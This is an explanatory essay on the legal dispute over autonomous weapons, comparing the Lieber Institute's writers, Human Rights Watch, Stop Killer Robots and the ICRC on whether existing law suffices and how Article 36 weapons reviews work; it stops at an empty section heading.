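# The Lieber Institute and the dispute over banning autonomous weapons

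## The institute, the treaty supporters and what each wants

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want a new treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, has wanted a narrower treaty since 2021. Much of what the Lieber Institute for Law & Warfare at West Point publishes is about how armed forces can use such weapons under existing law.

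### The weapons and the rules

According to the ICRC (2021), a person launches or switches on an autonomous weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a generalised description such as the signal of a certain kind of radar. The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by the fact that the user does not choose the specific target. The user also may not know which target the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

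Armed forces already have many weapons that meet that test. Benjamin Perrin, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, gives examples in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, an explainer for the American Society of International Law. The American Phalanx gun detects, tracks and fires at missiles approaching a ship. The Israeli Harpy flies over an area until it finds an enemy radar, then dives on it, and needs no prior intelligence about the radar's location. Perrin counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human supervises it and can override it, but not if a human must authorise each attack. A treaty on "autonomous weapons" could therefore cover equipment that navies rely on today, depending on how each proposal defines the term.

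The evidence of use against people is less clear. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, autonomously against militias. The manufacturer disputes this. In May 2021 the ICRC wrote that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which military lawyers usually call the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers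 to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. Customary law contains much the same duty. IHL also protects fighters who are out of action through wounds, sickness or surrender (*hors de combat*).

Lawyers differ on whether these rules apply to the weapon or to the people who use it. In Perrin's summary, the weapon itself "must be capable of" distinguishing civilians from combatants and must be able to judge proportionality. The ICRC places the duty on the people who use the weapon and expressly not on the weapon. A missile that cannot judge proportionality therefore looks inherently unlawful on Perrin's wording, but on the ICRC's it may still be lawful if the commander who launches it has made that judgment.

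### The Lieber Institute and who speaks for it

The institute is part of the law department of the US Military Academy at West Point, which educates many of the US Army's future officers. It is named after Francis Lieber, the main drafter of the 1863 instructions to the Union army that later served as a basis for the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions. The institute says its purpose is to keep the law of armed conflict relevant to contemporary warfare. It regards the lack of international agreement about that law as a problem, which it works on through research, teaching and events. Sean Watts, a professor of law, directs the institute with Colonel Winston Williams, the head of the department. The West Point Association of Graduates lists the ICRC among the institute's partners, and Watts sits on the reading committee for the ICRC's new commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, according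 to the institute's profile *Prof Sean Watts*.

Articles of War, the institute's online forum, opened in August 2020. One of its first posts, *Francis Lieber's Living Legacy* (2020), presented it as a place for practitioners of the law of war to engage with one another and stressed its ties to West Point and to the Army's corps of uniformed lawyers. Watts and Colonel Joshua Berry are the forum's editors-in-chief.

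A notice on the institute's website describes everything there and on Articles of War as the unofficial opinion of its authors, not the position of the academy, the Army, the Department of Defense or the US government. According to Articles of War's *Editorial Board* page, the forum does not screen articles to fit an editorial agenda and does not endorse what it publishes. On those terms, neither the institute nor the forum has an official position on a treaty. A forum can still lean one way, because editors choose what to publish and authors choose where to send their work.

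Each contributor's affiliation therefore needs checking. The Lieber Institute's *Authors* page marks most contributors as guests, including Perrin, Masoud Zamani, Brian Cox and Chris Jenks. Watts, Williams, Colonel Ronald Alcala (senior military fellow), Robert Lawless (director of research) and Hitoshi Nasu (senior faculty fellow) hold posts at the institute, and Brigadier General Shane Reeves founded it. The status of Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, is less clear. The page lists only the University of Reading as Schmitt's affiliation, but Strauss Center's *Michael Schmitt*, a profile from the University of Texas, adds the title of Francis Lieber Distinguished Scholar at the institute. It is fair to call Schmitt an institute scholar if one adds that Schmitt's main chair is elsewhere.

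The Lieber Institute's closest thing to a collective statement is the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which is still in preparation. Schmitt and Watts lead the work. Drafting began in January 2025 and is expected to continue into 2027. The manual is a guide for commanders and legal advisers to how international law applies to military AI today. Its partners include the US Naval War College and the Army Cyber Institute, but also the National University of Singapore and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. People can write a guide to present law without opposing a treaty, though the work does direct their effort to the rules states already have.

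### Two articles from the forum

Nasu, a professor of law at West Point, offered a constructive version of the existing-law approach in *LAWS Debate at the United Nations*, published in Articles of War in 2021. States have discussed "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Nasu thought their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had stalled on abstractions such as definitions and human control, and should instead work out technological parameters and turn them into legal requirements.

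The first parameter is accuracy and predictability. Existing law judges a soldier's identification of a target by what the soldier believed, but an algorithm produces probabilities, not beliefs, so Nasu would measure its performance objectively. How much reliability is enough remains an open question. Canada had argued for a high degree. Nasu sided with Finland, replying that a stricter standard for autonomous weapons than for older ones could push armies back towards less precise weapons. The reliability required would also vary with the setting and the munition the weapon carries.

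The second is surrender, where the article is most original. If a machine spared anyone who dropped a firearm, fighters could drop their guns, wait for the machine to leave and pick them up again. The ban on perfidy, which means betraying an enemy's trust in legal protection, would generally not cover this, because it applies only if someone is killed, injured or (for parties to Additional Protocol I) captured. Nasu suggested a universal surrender protocol that machines could recognise, and some way to take the surrendering fighter out of action.

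The third parameter covers safeguards such as self-destruction, deactivation or steering a munition away when civilians appear. Nasu pointed to existing rules that require many anti-personnel mines to destroy or deactivate themselves, and thought states could agree on a similar duty for autonomous weapons. It remained debatable whether a weapon that has missed its original target should shut down or keep searching.

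Nasu concluded that without foundational research on these points, discussion of a new treaty would be "premature (and unnecessary)". Only "premature" leaves room for a treaty once the research exists. A safeguard duty that states negotiate and accept would itself be new law, or close to it, so the article is less a defence of the status quo than its last paragraph suggests.

The forum has also published the opposite conclusion. Perrin and Zamani, both at the University of British Columbia, surveyed government positions in Articles of War's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), using a 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General, debates in the General Assembly's First Committee and working papers from the GGE. They sorted states into three camps:

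- **Traditionalists**, among them the United States, Russia and Israel, consider existing law sufficient. Russia would leave restrictions to each state's own legal review of new weapons. The United States rejects any fixed level of human judgment for every context.
- **Prohibitionists**, such as Serbia and Kiribati, want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons beyond human control.
- **Dualists**, among them Austria, the Netherlands, France, Germany and Italy, want a treaty that prohibits some systems or uses and regulates others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

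Perrin and Zamani observe that traditionalists and dualists both accept that some uses are unlawful and others permissible, but disagree about whether current law distinguishes between them well enough. Dualists also disagree among themselves about what makes a system unacceptable. The Netherlands considers whether a system can change its own task or goal without human approval, while France and Germany consider whether operators can still intervene. There is no settled meaning of "human approval". Perrin and Zamani nonetheless call a new treaty "increasingly urgent" and see non-binding measures as a possible interim step.

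The author list also includes Christof Heyns, who, as a UN special rapporteur, recommended a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013.

### Human Rights Watch and the campaign

Human Rights Watch and six other organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. At first they wanted the weapons banned before they existed. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called on states to prohibit the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", meaning those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. It argued that only an absolute ban could deal with all the dangers. It rejected the suggestion that armies might confine the weapons to deserts or the open sea, because armies rarely keep to such limits once they have stockpiled a weapon,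 and cited cluster munitions in Iraq and Lebanon as examples.

The formula changed around 2020. In August of that year, the technology news site DIGIT was still quoting Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch on the need for a "ban treaty". By October the organisation had a detailed list of treaty elements. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls for treaty to ban autonomous weapons* (2020) still used "ban" in its headline, but reported that the list included positive obligations as well as prohibitions.

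Human Rights Watch (2024) set out the current version of the proposed treaty in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. States would accept a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The submission lists components of this control, such as operators understanding how the system works, the system being predictable and reliable, and limits on the time and area of its operation. The treaty would prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, including any that always rely on data such as weight, heat or sound to select human targets. Positive obligations would ensure that nobody uses any other system without meaningful human control.

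The change from "ban" to "prohibit and regulate" is a smaller retreat than it sounds. Most of the old ban survives as the first prohibition. The treaty now has a wider scope, and it treats the targeting of people as a separate wrong because, in Human Rights Watch's view, a machine that reduces a person to data points strips that person of dignity. But the organisation has dropped any suggestion that a human must control every step, telling the GGE that "absolute human control is not required" (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

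It has also changed its position on where to negotiate. The 2024 submission said that the CCW had gone as far as it could. Yet in September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the CCW's parties to use their November Review Conference to adopt the GGE's draft text and a mandate to negotiate. That text lacked the ban on targeting people, which Human Rights Watch said could be added during the negotiations.

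Stop Killer Robots, now a coalition of more than 270 organisations, wants a binding treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. In an August briefing, the coalition said that nothing less than a move to negotiations would be acceptable that year (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). It also described how a majority of the CCW's parties could bring about a negotiating conference open to all states.

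### The Red Cross position

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, but left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it called for new binding rules and made three recommendations, though it never asked for a general ban.

States should rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, defined as those whose design or manner of use leaves people unable sufficiently to understand, predict and explain their effects. They should also rule out the use of autonomous weapons against human beings, through a prohibition on systems "designed or used to apply force against persons". Everything else they should regulate through a combination of limits:

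- on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- on duration, geographical area and scale of use;
- on the situation, for example only where no civilians are present;
- on the interaction between human and machine, so that people can supervise effectively, intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

The ICRC gives different grounds for the two prohibitions. It considers that existing law already forbids some unpredictable weapons as indiscriminate, so the first prohibition would largely make an existing rule explicit. It bases the second on ethics as well as on the protection of civilians and of fighters *hors de combat*, and here it asks states to go furthest beyond existing law. In a later advocacy paper, the ICRC says that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

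The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) responds to the GGE's draft report. The ICRC accepted the draft as a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It asked states to keep the definition of LAWS, the detailed measures on human judgement and control, and the requirements for realistic testing. It also endorsed the draft's prohibition on using LAWS when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. This prohibition is closer to existing law than the ICRC's 2021 formula. The draft keeps the demand that people be able to explain how the weapon works, but as a requirement in a separate paragraph.

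The ICRC still wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The draft contained no such prohibition, and the working paper proposed one for any LAWS that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" would trigger, or whose target profile represents people. Kiribati, which Perrin and Zamani class as prohibitionist, had proposed the same wording. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, for instance against soldiers trying to surrender. It also feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

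The other proposed addition would allow LAWS to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. In 2021 this was only an example of a possible limit. Earlier versions of the GGE's text had contained the rule. The ICRC defends it with the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops but, unlike a tank, may be back in civilian service by the time an autonomous weapon strikes.

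The ICRC made neither addition a condition for opening talks. The GGE adopted its report on 4 September (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), and the argument about people as targets continued afterwards. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on its law and policy blog, urges states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

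| Who | Would prohibit | Would regulate | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieber Institute | No institutional position | No institutional position | None |
| Nasu in Articles of War, 2021 | Nothing beyond existing law | Accuracy and predictability, treatment of surrender, safeguards | Technical parameters turned into legal requirements; no treaty talks before the research |
| Perrin and Zamani in Articles of War, 2025 | The most egregious uses | Other uses | New treaty, perhaps with interim non-binding measures |
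| Human Rights Watch, 2016 | All fully autonomous weapons | No second tier | Binding ban, possibly a CCW protocol |
| Human Rights Watch, 2024 | Systems that inherently lack meaningful human control; systems that target people | All other systems that select and engage targets by sensor | New treaty, at that time outside the CCW |
| Stop Killer Robots, 2026 | Some autonomous weapons | The rest | New treaty, within the CCW or by another procedure |
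| ICRC, 2021 | Unpredictable systems; systems used against people | The rest, by target, duration, area, scale, situation and human supervision | New binding rules, with policy standards as a complement |
| ICRC, August 2026 | LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires; LAWS that target people | The rest, with use only against military objectives by nature | Treaty that CCW parties negotiate from the GGE text |

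## Whether existing law is enough

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic concluded in *Losing Humanity* that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with IHL and that governments should ban them. Schmitt (2013) replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that a ban was "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". Schmitt chaired the international law department of the US Naval War College at the time and wrote in a personal capacity. The Reading chair and Lieber Institute title came later, so the article is not a Lieber Institute publication, though West Point lawyers have since cited it.

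The argument has four steps:

1. A weapon that is unlawful in itself differs from a lawful weapon that someone uses unlawfully.
2. Autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful in itself.
3. The rules on using weapons apply in full to autonomous ones, and armed forces can follow them.
4. If a system cannot meet the rules, existing law already forbids it. A ban would therefore add nothing, and it could cost commanders weapons that spare civilians.

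### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt accused *Losing Humanity* of blurring the distinction between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and lawful weapons that are used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops, while a rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it. Schmitt illustrated the distinction with the Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the Gulf War of 1990–91. They were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city reliably, so launching them at cities was unlawful. The missile itself was not an unlawful weapon, because Iraq could still have used it lawfully against troops in open desert.

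Under customary law, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes combatants suffering that serves no military purpose, if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can control its effects. Suffering depends on what the munition does to a body, regardless of who or what chose the target. Schmitt argued that even a system that cannot tell civilians from combatants could be lawful in itself, because a force could use it where there are no civilians, such as against tanks in a remote desert or from warships far from shipping routes. But he said that a weapon designed to attack people in cities must be able to distinguish fighters from civilians, and that one meant for empty areas must be unable to stray out of them.

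Human Rights Watch responded to the desert example in *Making the Case* by arguing that armies do not keep to such limits once they own the weapon. This prediction does not contradict Schmitt's reading of the law, and he conceded that the unlawful use of lawful weapons is "far from rare". But it is a reason to change the law. The International Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, a December 2021 paper with Human Rights Watch, that some states had also called existing law adequate for cluster munitions, which other states banned in 2008 anyway.

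Unpredictability is a more direct challenge to the claim that autonomy is legally neutral. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes that react to countless features of their surroundings. If users cannot anticipate what a weapon will attack, they cannot confine it to lawful uses. Schmitt's comparison of malfunctions to a missile that loses its guidance is weak, because that missile has broken down, while a system that has learned from data may work as designed and still pick a target nobody foresaw. Schmitt's own test can rule out extreme cases, since it condemns weapons with uncontrollable effects, and the ICRC also thinks that existing law already forbids some unpredictable weapons. It is still unclear how unpredictable a weapon must be to be unlawful.

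Schmitt also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "left the drawing board". Even in 2013, that claim depended on a narrow definition of full autonomy, since Schmitt classed the Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences as human-supervised autonomous systems. The claim is now out of date. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years before the article appeared.

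### Judgement on the battlefield

When there is doubt about whether a person is a lawful target, attackers must treat that person as a civilian. The rule applies once the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Schmitt admitted that turning this standard into an algorithm would be "highly challenging", but thought it possible in principle. The system would lower its estimate of the likelihood that a person is a lawful target if its sensors picked up signs that the person is a child, and raise it if they picked up signs that the person is firing a weapon. People would set the level of doubt at which the system holds its fire, based on where they meant to use it.

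Proportionality requires estimating civilian harm and judging military advantage. US forces already estimate the harm with a standard procedure that accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the structure of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians are inside. Schmitt expected machines to do this about as well. Military advantage is harder to judge because a target's value changes. Destroying a command post, for example, matters more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage robustly, and proposed that people set a maximum level of civilian harm in advance for a type of target, such as a tank. This limit would have to be very conservative. The system might raise it for a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it.

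The International Human Rights Clinic objected that no programmer can prepare a machine for the infinite number of situations it may face, and that small changes in the facts can change the lawful response. It argued that proportionality requires moral reasoning as well as calculation. Distinction often depends on judging people's intentions from their tone of voice, facial expressions or local customs, because fighters may not wear uniforms and uniformed soldiers may be wounded or surrendering.

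Some of this is a forecast about technology, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, so a categorical claim that machines cannot interpret behaviour is a poor basis for a permanent legal rule. The point about timing is stronger. Schmitt's ceiling of X reflects the commander's judgement only while the situation still resembles the one the commander had in mind. That will usually be true of a system that attacks within minutes in a small area, but it may not be true of one that roams for days. Schmitt's premises therefore lead to limits on duration and area much like those the ICRC wants in a treaty.

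The two sides also compare machines with different people. The clinic compares them with an attentive human who can sense that a stranger means no harm. Schmitt pointed to the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after convincing themselves that it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over Iraq for a close look, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. IHL requires people to be reasonable, not perfect, and Schmitt would hold machines to the same standard.

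Schmitt relied most on a rule that *Losing Humanity* had not examined, the duty to take precautions. Attackers must choose the available weapon that endangers civilians least, provided they lose no military advantage. If a human-controlled weapon could achieve the same result with less civilian harm and without significant risk to its operator, using the autonomous one is unlawful. Schmitt also used the rule to argue against a ban. If an autonomous weapon would cause less harm than the alternative, banning it would let a commander lawfully use the more harmful weapon as long as the harm was not excessive, and more civilians might die. Schmitt acknowledged that nobody could yet show that autonomous weapons would be the safer choice. The argument is stronger against the total ban that Human Rights Watch wanted then than against a treaty that would allow most systems under regulation.

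### What a ban would add

Schmitt argued that a ban is redundant and that it would give up useful weapons. The two claims must apply to different weapons, the first to those that cannot comply with existing law and the second to those that can. His argument therefore depends on states being able to tell the two kinds apart and largely agreeing on which is which.

In *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, a 2020 article giving their personal views, Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy of West Point's law department found "strong arguments" that existing law is adequate, "assuming states properly interpret and apply this legal framework". They also listed large questions that a new instrument might clarify and that are otherwise left to each state's interpretation: what a commander must know before using such a weapon, whether humans must be able to override it,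 what its sensors must be able to detect, and who is liable for unlawful force.

Treaty supporters see the disagreement among states as evidence that the law needs work. The ICRC warned the GGE in 2021 that some states might develop and use weapons that others consider unlawful. Delegations again took sharply different positions when the GGE met in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). States also argue over the meaning of treaties they have signed, so disagreement about a rule does not prove that the rule is missing. But such disagreement makes it hard to assume that no government will acquire a weapon that another considers forbidden.

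A treaty could also cover conduct that the redundancy argument leaves out. As the International Human Rights Clinic noted, IHL mostly governs the use of weapons, whereas arms races and the spread of weapons to armed groups begin with development and production. IHL also applies only in armed conflict, so a police force that used an autonomous weapon in peacetime would come under human rights law, which allows killing only as a last resort to protect life.

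How much a treaty adds depends on its text. According to a 2026 post listed on the Lieber Institute's *Emerging Technologies* page, the GGE's final report did little more than restate existing IHL. Schmitt's charge of redundancy applies more to such a text than to a prohibition on using autonomous weapons to target people.

### Responsibility for mistakes

*Losing Humanity* argued that there was no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility for what a fully autonomous weapon did. Schmitt called this a false premise, because people still program the weapon and decide where to send it. A programmer who instructs it to commit war crimes is guilty of them. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a system that cannot recognise civilians into an area where civilians mix with fighters. Commanders are liable if they order such an attack, or if they know of it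 and fail to act.

Somebody is plainly at fault in each of those examples, but the International Human Rights Clinic was concerned with a commander who could neither predict nor control what the system did, and with the practical and legal obstacles to suing its programmer or manufacturer. Reeves and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, who considered international law well prepared for intentional crimes involving autonomous weapons but perhaps not for reckless ones. Accidents with ordinary weapons often leave nobody criminally guilty either. The lack of criminal responsibility matters more for autonomous weapons if they make such accidents common, or if armies can use unpredictability as an excuse.

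Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, raised a related problem in *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, written for the Lieber Institute's Articles of War just after the CCW's December 2021 meeting. Cox called the usual claim that existing rules are adequate "not entirely accurate", and blamed a common misstatement of proportionality. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had described the rule as forbidding attacks that *would cause* excessive civilian deaths. The actual test is the *expected* harm, judged on the information reasonably available to the attackers at the time.

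Schmitt states the rule in the same way. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the strike kills fifteen, the attack was lawful provided that five was not excessive. Cox draws a conclusion from this that Schmitt does not, which is that an autonomous weapon that causes fewer civilian deaths has not improved "compliance" with proportionality, because compliance does not depend on the actual death toll. If people fear autonomous weapons because of the harm they may actually cause, Cox argues, states will have to rework their ideas of compliance and accountability.

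Cox's concession is more telling because he was not an ally of the campaign and opposed a treaty process outside the CCW on strategic grounds. The concession has a limit, though, because a commander's expectations must be reasonable. If tests show that a system mistakes one civilian truck in fifty for a military one, a commander who releases it on a busy road cannot claim that such mistakes were unexpected. The rule therefore protects civilians better the more attackers know about their weapon.

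### The moral objection

Many treaty supporters would oppose letting a machine kill people even if engineers solved all these problems and it complied with IHL more reliably than any soldier. The International Human Rights Clinic relied on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that human dignity depends on who decides to kill and how, as well as on the outcome. The decision-maker must recognise the target as a human being, understand what the loss of a life means, and reflect on whether there is good reason to take it. The clinic argues that a machine can do none of these things. It adds that target profiles may carry over the biases of their designers and data, with lethal results.

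Schmitt's 2013 reply barely addresses the claim that a machine wrongs even a lawful target by killing without understanding. *Losing Humanity* had argued that compassion restrains soldiers, and Schmitt answered that emotion also drives atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans. That is a fair response to the idea that feelings protect civilians, but it doesn't answer the claim about lawful targets.

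Long-range weapons pose a problem for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a map reference does not recognise any of the people there as individuals, yet few campaigners call artillery an affront to dignity. They can reply that the gunner has decided to attack that place at that moment, while the user of an autonomous weapon has decided only to attack whoever turns out to fit a profile. The difference is real, but it shrinks as the weapon searches a smaller area and strikes sooner after launch.

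The moral case has become central to the debate since the CCW's Review Conference ended on 20 November 2026 without what the ICRC (2026) called a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A 3 December post on the ICRC's blog calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, based on the principle that machines should not decide who lives or dies. The blog accepts outside contributions, so its posts do not necessarily represent the ICRC's position, but this one matches it.

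### Two test cases

A system that shoots down incoming rockets, such as Israel's Iron Dome or the American C-RAM, a gun that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, targets munitions in flight. Their speed and path help identify them, and operators may have only seconds to respond. Before switching the system on, a commander can weigh the danger from falling debris and the danger to nearby aircraft. A commander who carelessly sets it up beside a civilian air route is clearly to blame. The dignity argument does not apply because the system does not target people.

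Cox used the C-RAM defence system to question the phrase "meaningful human control". C-RAM can run with an operator approving each shot, with an operator supervising, or with no operator, and in every mode it relies on judgements its engineers made beforehand. Existing law looks sufficient for this weapon, and the treaty proposals would regulate such systems rather than ban them. *Losing Humanity* itself set aside such automatic defences.

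Another hypothetical case is a system that patrols a front line, with no civilians for miles, and attacks people whose shape, heat and equipment match a profile of enemy infantry. A soldier sees it coming, drops their rifle and raises both hands.

The law protects soldiers from the moment they are wounded or surrender, which can happen wherever there are soldiers. Schmitt's desert example fails for this reason. He reasoned that a weapon unable to recognise protected people would not harm them if used where there were none, but keeping the weapon away from civilians does not prevent it from attacking soldiers who surrender.

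It is harder to say whether the attack is a violation. Additional Protocol I protects anyone whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*, but here no human attacker is watching. If the commander released the system against an encircled unit that was likely to surrender, knowing that it could not detect surrender, there is a strong case against the commander under existing law. If the surrender was unforeseeable, individual guilt is doubtful even though a surrendering soldier was killed, because the law, as Cox described it, focuses on expectations. Defenders of existing law can fairly add that bombs and shells also kill soldiers who would have surrendered.

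Better sensors might solve part of this, which is why Nasu proposed a surrender signal that machines could recognise. But states would have to agree on the signal, and existing law does not supply one. In Asaro's view, the machine would still wrong the soldier who kept hold of the rifle.

The case is no longer hypothetical. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying of the area chosen for the Bakhmut attack that "we know everything will be dead" after the launch. A wounded soldier there would have had no way to stop the attack. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive also treated people as a special case. According to Schmitt, it cleared human-supervised systems for the local defence of bases and vehicles, except for "selecting humans as targets". Uses outside the permitted categories were not prohibited but needed approval from senior officials.

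### The Martens clause and public opinion

Treaty supporters also argue from the Martens clause, a part of existing law that first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued in its 2018 report *Heed the Call* that fully autonomous weapons would fail both tests, and that public and government opinion shows what public conscience dictates.

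The main disagreement is over which cases count as "covered" by existing treaties. The International Human Rights Clinic thinks the Martens Clause applies because no treaty is devoted to autonomous weapons. Schmitt sees the clause as a failsafe for gaps, and he thinks the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions leave few. He thought it exceptionally unlikely that a weapon would comply with every other rule and be unlawful under the clause alone. The International Court of Justice has said that the clause proved effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology, which suggests that it still has a role, but the court's remark does not establish how large that role is.

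Polls are the usual evidence of public conscience. Reeves and colleagues report that in late 2018 the research company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Of the respondents, 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. In the United States, 52% were opposed.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that survey answers depend on context. American support rose when the survey described the weapons as protecting US troops. Horowitz concluded in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that it was "too early to argue" from public opposition that the weapons breach the clause. Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, disputed his method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that Horowitz had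 measured when people will set their conscience aside rather than what it tells them, because his survey presented military benefits but no moral concerns or unwanted side effects.

Carpenter is right that willingness to make an exception differs from moral approval. But a question about killer robots without any context is not a neutral measure of conscience either, and military lawyers are not the only people who doubt the polling. According to a blog post published by the ICRC (2017), most surveys found people deeply disturbed by these weapons, but there are "obvious problems" in reading the dictates of public conscience from opinion polls. In 2026 Articles of War published another piece on the subject, *Using (and Abusing) Polling*, which the Lieber Institute says is based on its author's article in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*.

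Polls support the case for a new treaty better than they support a claim that existing law already bans a weapon. To rely on a poll for the second claim, campaigners must establish that the Martens clause can forbid a weapon by itself and that survey answers express the clause's "dictates of public conscience". Governments negotiating a treaty can prohibit a weapon simply because their citizens find it abhorrent, so they don't have to establish either point.

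## Weapons reviews as an alternative to prohibition

Schmitt's argument that existing law forbids the worst autonomous weapons works only if someone identifies those weapons before troops use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives that task to the state that wants the weapon. Opponents of a treaty have relied heavily on Article 36, and Articles of War has published a good deal about how to conduct these reviews well.

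### The duty and who has it

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers imports, so a state that buys a drone from an ally must still make its own determination. It may conclude that the weapon is lawful in some settings but not in others.

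The Protocol has 174 parties. In *Same but Different*, Natalia Jevglevskaja (2024) wrote that about 20 of them had a known review procedure. The United States, Israel and Türkiye also review weapons, although none has joined the Protocol.

The ICRC considers that the duty to review new weapons arguably applies to every state. The US Department of Defense disagrees, as Michael Meier (2025) explains in *Unleashing Drone Dominance*. It sees too little state practice, and too little evidence that states consider reviews legally required, to establish a customary rule. The department instead reviews weapons under its own policy, which dates from 1974 and predates the Protocol. It uses the reviews to check that its weapons comply with customary law and the treaties that bind the United States. Army rules call for a legal review early in a weapon's development or purchase, and a final one before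 troops receive it. However, the department can change its policy, while parties to the Protocol are bound by treaty to conduct reviews.

### The steps of a review

No treaty lays down a method. In outline, a reviewer does the following:

1. Describe the weapon and its intended use. For an autonomous weapon this means the sensors and the vehicle as well as the munition and the software. Jevglevskaja points out that an unstable platform can spoil the accuracy of a system whose target recognition works correctly. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets to a person needs a review at all.
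2. Check whether a treaty that binds the state bans the weapon outright. This can be simple. Rain Liivoja, a senior fellow of the Lieber Institute, gives the example of anti-personnel mines in *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, a 2024 post. The device is easy to understand and the Ottawa Convention defines it concisely.
3. Check the general rules on suffering, aim and controllable effects, which decide whether a weapon is unlawful in itself.
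4. Set conditions of use where the weapon is lawful only in some circumstances.
5. Review the weapon again if it changes significantly, for example because troops fit a different munition or use it against new kinds of target.

In *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (2025), Davit Khachatryan reduces the American procedure to three questions. Does any rule ban the weapon? Can forces use it in a way that violates distinction, proportionality or the ban on unnecessary suffering? Do its safeguards and human controls keep foreseeable use within the law? Read literally, the second question would rule out even a rifle, because forces can use one unlawfully, so the review has to depend mainly on the third.

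Reviews offer a real alternative to prohibition when they attach conditions to a weapon's approval. Jevglevskaja imagines a system for attacking hostile vessels that, in tests, mistakes friendly fishing boats for targets because the two share some features. The reviewer could demand an additional system for identifying friendly craft, or require a person to intervene before every attack. Khachatryan mentions an unnamed loitering munition that reportedly passed review only for open battlefields until its sensors could better distinguish fighters from civilians and medical staff.

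### What autonomy adds

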